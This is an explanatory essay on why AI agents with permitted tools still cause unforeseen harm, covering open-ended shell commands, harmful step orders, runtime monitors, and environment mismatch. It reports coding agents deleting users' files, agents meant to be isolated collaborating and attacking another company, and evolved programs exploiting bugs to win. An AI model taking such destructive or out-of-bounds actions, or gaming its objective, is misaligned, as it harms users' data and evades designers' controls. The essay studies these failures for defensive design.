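The program found no plans with the manufacturing steps in the wrong order in either version. Spieker and colleagues warn that the discarded part could still contain some. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the average probability of a wrongly ordered plan could be from 0 to 2.6%. The program can narrow this range by going back to the largest discarded branches. In a sample of 50 inputs, five rounds of this reduced the median discarded probability from 2.7% to 2.1%.

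A second test used a model that writes molecules in a chemical notation and has about 2,700 possible tokens. Building and checking one chain took about nine minutes on average, even with a limit of 20 tokens. The program found no chemically valid molecule for 110 of the 200 prompts. For the other 90, chemically invalid molecules accounted for about 66% of the probability of complete outputs.

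## Permitted actions with unforeseen effects

A model checker can calculate how likely a policy is to reach a bad state, but only if someone has put that state in the model. The can robot's model doesn't include laptops, so none of the methods described so far would rule out a robot that breaks one while searching. Every action is declared and valid, but the result is one the designers thought they had excluded. This can happen because an action has an open-ended argument, because permitted steps combine into something nobody listed, or because the environment doesn't behave like its model.

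### Open-ended arguments

Many coding agents have a tool that runs any text as a command on the computer. It is a single entry in the list of tools, but each different text is a separate action. With 95 printable characters, there are about 6 × 10^197 possible commands of 100 characters. A grammar can guarantee that the model writes a correctly formed call, but if the argument can be any text, the grammar doesn't limit what the command does.

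*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) quotes the description of one such tool, which lists its side effects as "anything the command does", including creating files, installing software and using the network. By default, the surrounding software blocks a few destructive commands, such as forced deletion of whole folders. Commands must also start in the project's workspace and finish within ten minutes. These limits restrict a command's wording, starting location and duration, but not its effects. For example, running a project's tests is one of the tool's intended uses, but if one of those tests empties a folder, the agent has deleted files.

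Even the full text of a command may not determine its effect. On Mac and Linux computers, $HOME normally stands for the location of the user's home folder, and the system fills in the location when the command runs. A command to delete $HOME is harmless if an earlier step has set $HOME to an empty temporary folder, but if that step failed, the command deletes the user's own files.

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, in the most common case the model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary directory and then deleted the real $HOME by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database records one user's report of losing most of the files in a Mac's home folder.

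OpenAI already knew about this kind of harm, since its system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, treats data-destructive actions as a separate risk. To keep an agent from deleting the wrong files, the software also has to check which files a particular command will delete. OpenAI added such a check in August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

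### Harmless steps in a harmful order

Redefining a variable and deleting a temporary folder are both routine, and the harm came from combining them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the simpler example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file.

Suppose an agent has only these two actions, and the file lists salaries. Reading it reveals nothing to outsiders, and a message sent before the agent reads it can't contain any of it. Two steps can go in four ways:

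| First step | Second step | Can the salaries leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | No |
| Send | Send | No |
| Send | Read | No |
| Read | Send | Yes |

An agent that chooses at random between reading and sending a message, with equal probability at each step, breaks the rule against sending a message after a read in 25% of two-step runs. Over ten steps, it breaks the rule in 98.9% of runs, because only 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences put every message before every read. A fixed list of allowed actions could prevent this only by banning one of the two actions.

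Schneider's solution is a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read", which allows sending only in the first. If the policy's state records whether the agent has read a file, an ordinary mask can set the probability of "send" to exactly zero after a read. The rule is stricter than most designers would want, because after reading any file the agent can't send even messages unrelated to it, such as a lunch invitation.

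Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Schneider proves that a monitor that observes only the steps taken so far can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged by itself and every violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. "No sending after a read" meets these conditions, but "no message reveals anything about the salaries" does not. Suppose the agent reads the file and sends the message "yes". The message reveals that somebody earns over £100,000 if the agent sends "yes" only in that case, but it reveals nothing if the agent would have sent "yes" whatever the file contained. The monitor observes the same run either way, just as the shields of Heck and colleagues observed the same history from a safe policy and an unsafe one.

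*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reduces the problem to one logical rule, that capabilities p₁ and p₂ together produce q. If q is forbidden, a system with either capability alone is safe, but a system with both is not. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) concludes that checking components one at a time gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, however carefully each one is designed. Two agents that are each safe alone can likewise be unsafe together if they can combine their capabilities.

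The proof is short, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* describes its counterexample as intentionally minimal. The proof doesn't show that harmful combinations are common, or that designers can't check combinations directly. But with 20 tools, they would have 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls to check, even before counting the arguments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that should have been isolated from one another in an OpenAI evaluation worked together, reached milestones they could not have reached alone, and attacked another company.

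### A calendar agent

A harmful combination can also arise in ordinary office work. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the attendees, but the email reveals what the appointment is for. The agent needs all three tools to do its job, and nobody has attacked it.

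Doshi and colleagues turn the designers' wishes into two rules that software can check:

- An email must not contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee once.

They suggest that a cautious designer could enforce the first rule by blocking all emails once the agent has listed the events. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, so it could never send the emails that the second rule requires. Their more flexible option is to hide the details of unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

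To enforce such rules, the software needs information about which data are private and which tools can send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool come with labels that supply it. They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that checks every possible run of a formal model up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The test covered a model of the tools rather than working software, and a wrong label would undermine the guarantee.

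*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls while an agent runs. It records each call's inputs and outputs and the tools' state. Before a new call, it checks whether adding that call to the record would break a rule, such as one requiring the agent to authenticate the user first. Like Schneider's monitor, it can stop only the combinations that somebody has written a rule against.

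### Environments that differ from their models

Rules about arguments and sequences can also fail if the designers are wrong about how the environment works. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that any model of the open world leaves something out. In one example, a self-driving car obeys traffic rules and yields to pedestrians but splashes them by driving fast through puddles. Driving fast is the best action under a model that includes travel time but not splashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the more general point that an objective about one aspect of the environment can imply indifference to all the others.

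Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects are hard to identify in advance if they don't stop the system from completing its task. The car still arrives on time, so testing its journey times would not reveal the problem. Some effects appear only in new surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem emerged only once people in Asia were using the product.

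Software environments can also differ from what an agent assumes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026) reports a developer's claim that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

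*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an older example. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the more successful ones. The network's output passed through an exponential function so that it could choose from a wide range of squares. With such a function, an internal value of 14 becomes a coordinate of about 1.2 million.

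The evolved network won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

Every square exists on an infinite board, and the opponents' programs accepted these moves, though Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent". In the Mountain Car run, by contrast, the action 20 was never legal. The distant moves were harmful because of how the opponents stored the board. A square grid with sides of 1.2 million squares needs about 1.4 terabytes at one byte per square. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have needed one more entry for such a move.

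### What randomness adds

Randomness doesn't add actions to the set, but it causes a policy to take permitted actions that it usually avoids, including some that nobody has tested. Suppose one permitted command has an unknown harmful effect, and the policy picks it on average once in 100,000 steps. The command probably wouldn't appear in a trial of 10,000 steps, but it would appear about 100 times in ten million steps of normal use.

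Random draws become much less likely to produce a particular sequence of actions as the sequence gets longer. If harm requires two specific actions in a row, and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the pair occurs about once in a million steps. Five such actions in a row would occur about once in 10^15 steps. Training can find longer sequences because it builds on partial successes. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, an evolutionary algorithm found a way of completing the first level of the video game Q\*bert that triggered a bug and raised the best score by a learning program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers hadn't known about the bug.

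However, a policy doesn't have to be random to use untested actions. The tic-tac-toe network took the board as input and gave a move as output, and the random variation was in its evolution. A network like this gives the same move every time it sees the same board, so it can crash one opponent after another without random draws during play.

A deterministic policy can also take an action rarely, if the action depends on an unusual input. Suppose policy A picks the harmful command at random once in 100,000 steps, while policy B picks it only when a sensor gives a particular reading, which also happens once in 100,000 steps. Both use the command equally often, so making a policy deterministic doesn't by itself prevent it from taking untested actions.

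Testing policy B once on an input shows which action it will always take for that input. A randomised policy can take a new action even in a state that testers have already tried. If an action has a probability of one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 draws in the same state for a 95% chance of seeing it. They may be able to read the probability directly from the network, but that doesn't show what the action does.

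A different disadvantage of deterministic policies is that many copies can fail at once. If a thousand copies of policy B get the rare reading at the same moment, all of them use the harmful command, whereas probably none of a thousand copies of policy A would use it in that step. Sampled language models can fail in both ways, since Jones and colleagues found that the probability of bad behaviour varies from query to query. The environment can also be random. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot that slips while pushing a box scratches the wall 20% of the time. If it slips on 5% of pushes, it scratches the wall on 1% of all pushes, whether or not its policy is random.

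### What to specify besides the actions

Designers need to specify what an action's arguments may refer to when the action runs. For example, the software should replace $HOME with the actual location before it checks whether the agent may delete that folder. Designers also need to specify which earlier steps in a sequence matter, so that the software can record them.

Limits on resources need numbers. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time but not a rule that nobody should be denied a resource forever, because at any moment the wait might still end. The choice of which resource to limit also matters. The shell tool described above stops commands after 120 seconds by default, which would not have interrupted a deletion that took 103 seconds. At that deletion's average speed, a limit of 100 files without confirmation would have stopped it in about a fifth of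 a second.

Effects are the hardest to specify, because designers can't list all the bad ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers penalising any change to the environment, but warns that the agent might then try to prevent changes by nature or by other people. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent learns about side effects from feedback and can lose a little performance to avoid them. With an allowance of 5%, a car could take 21 minutes on a 20-minute journey to avoid puddles. The researchers don't recommend this method where safety is critical, because it puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects.

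Designers can also specify what must stay the same, such as every file outside one folder. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, can enforce this rule even for commands nobody thought of. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the Codex deletions occurred mainly when the agent had full access and ran without a sandbox or automatic review. But a sandbox wouldn't keep the medical appointment out of the calendar agent's email, because the agent needs access to both the calendar and email. To prevent that disclosure, the designers also need a rule about what the email may contain.
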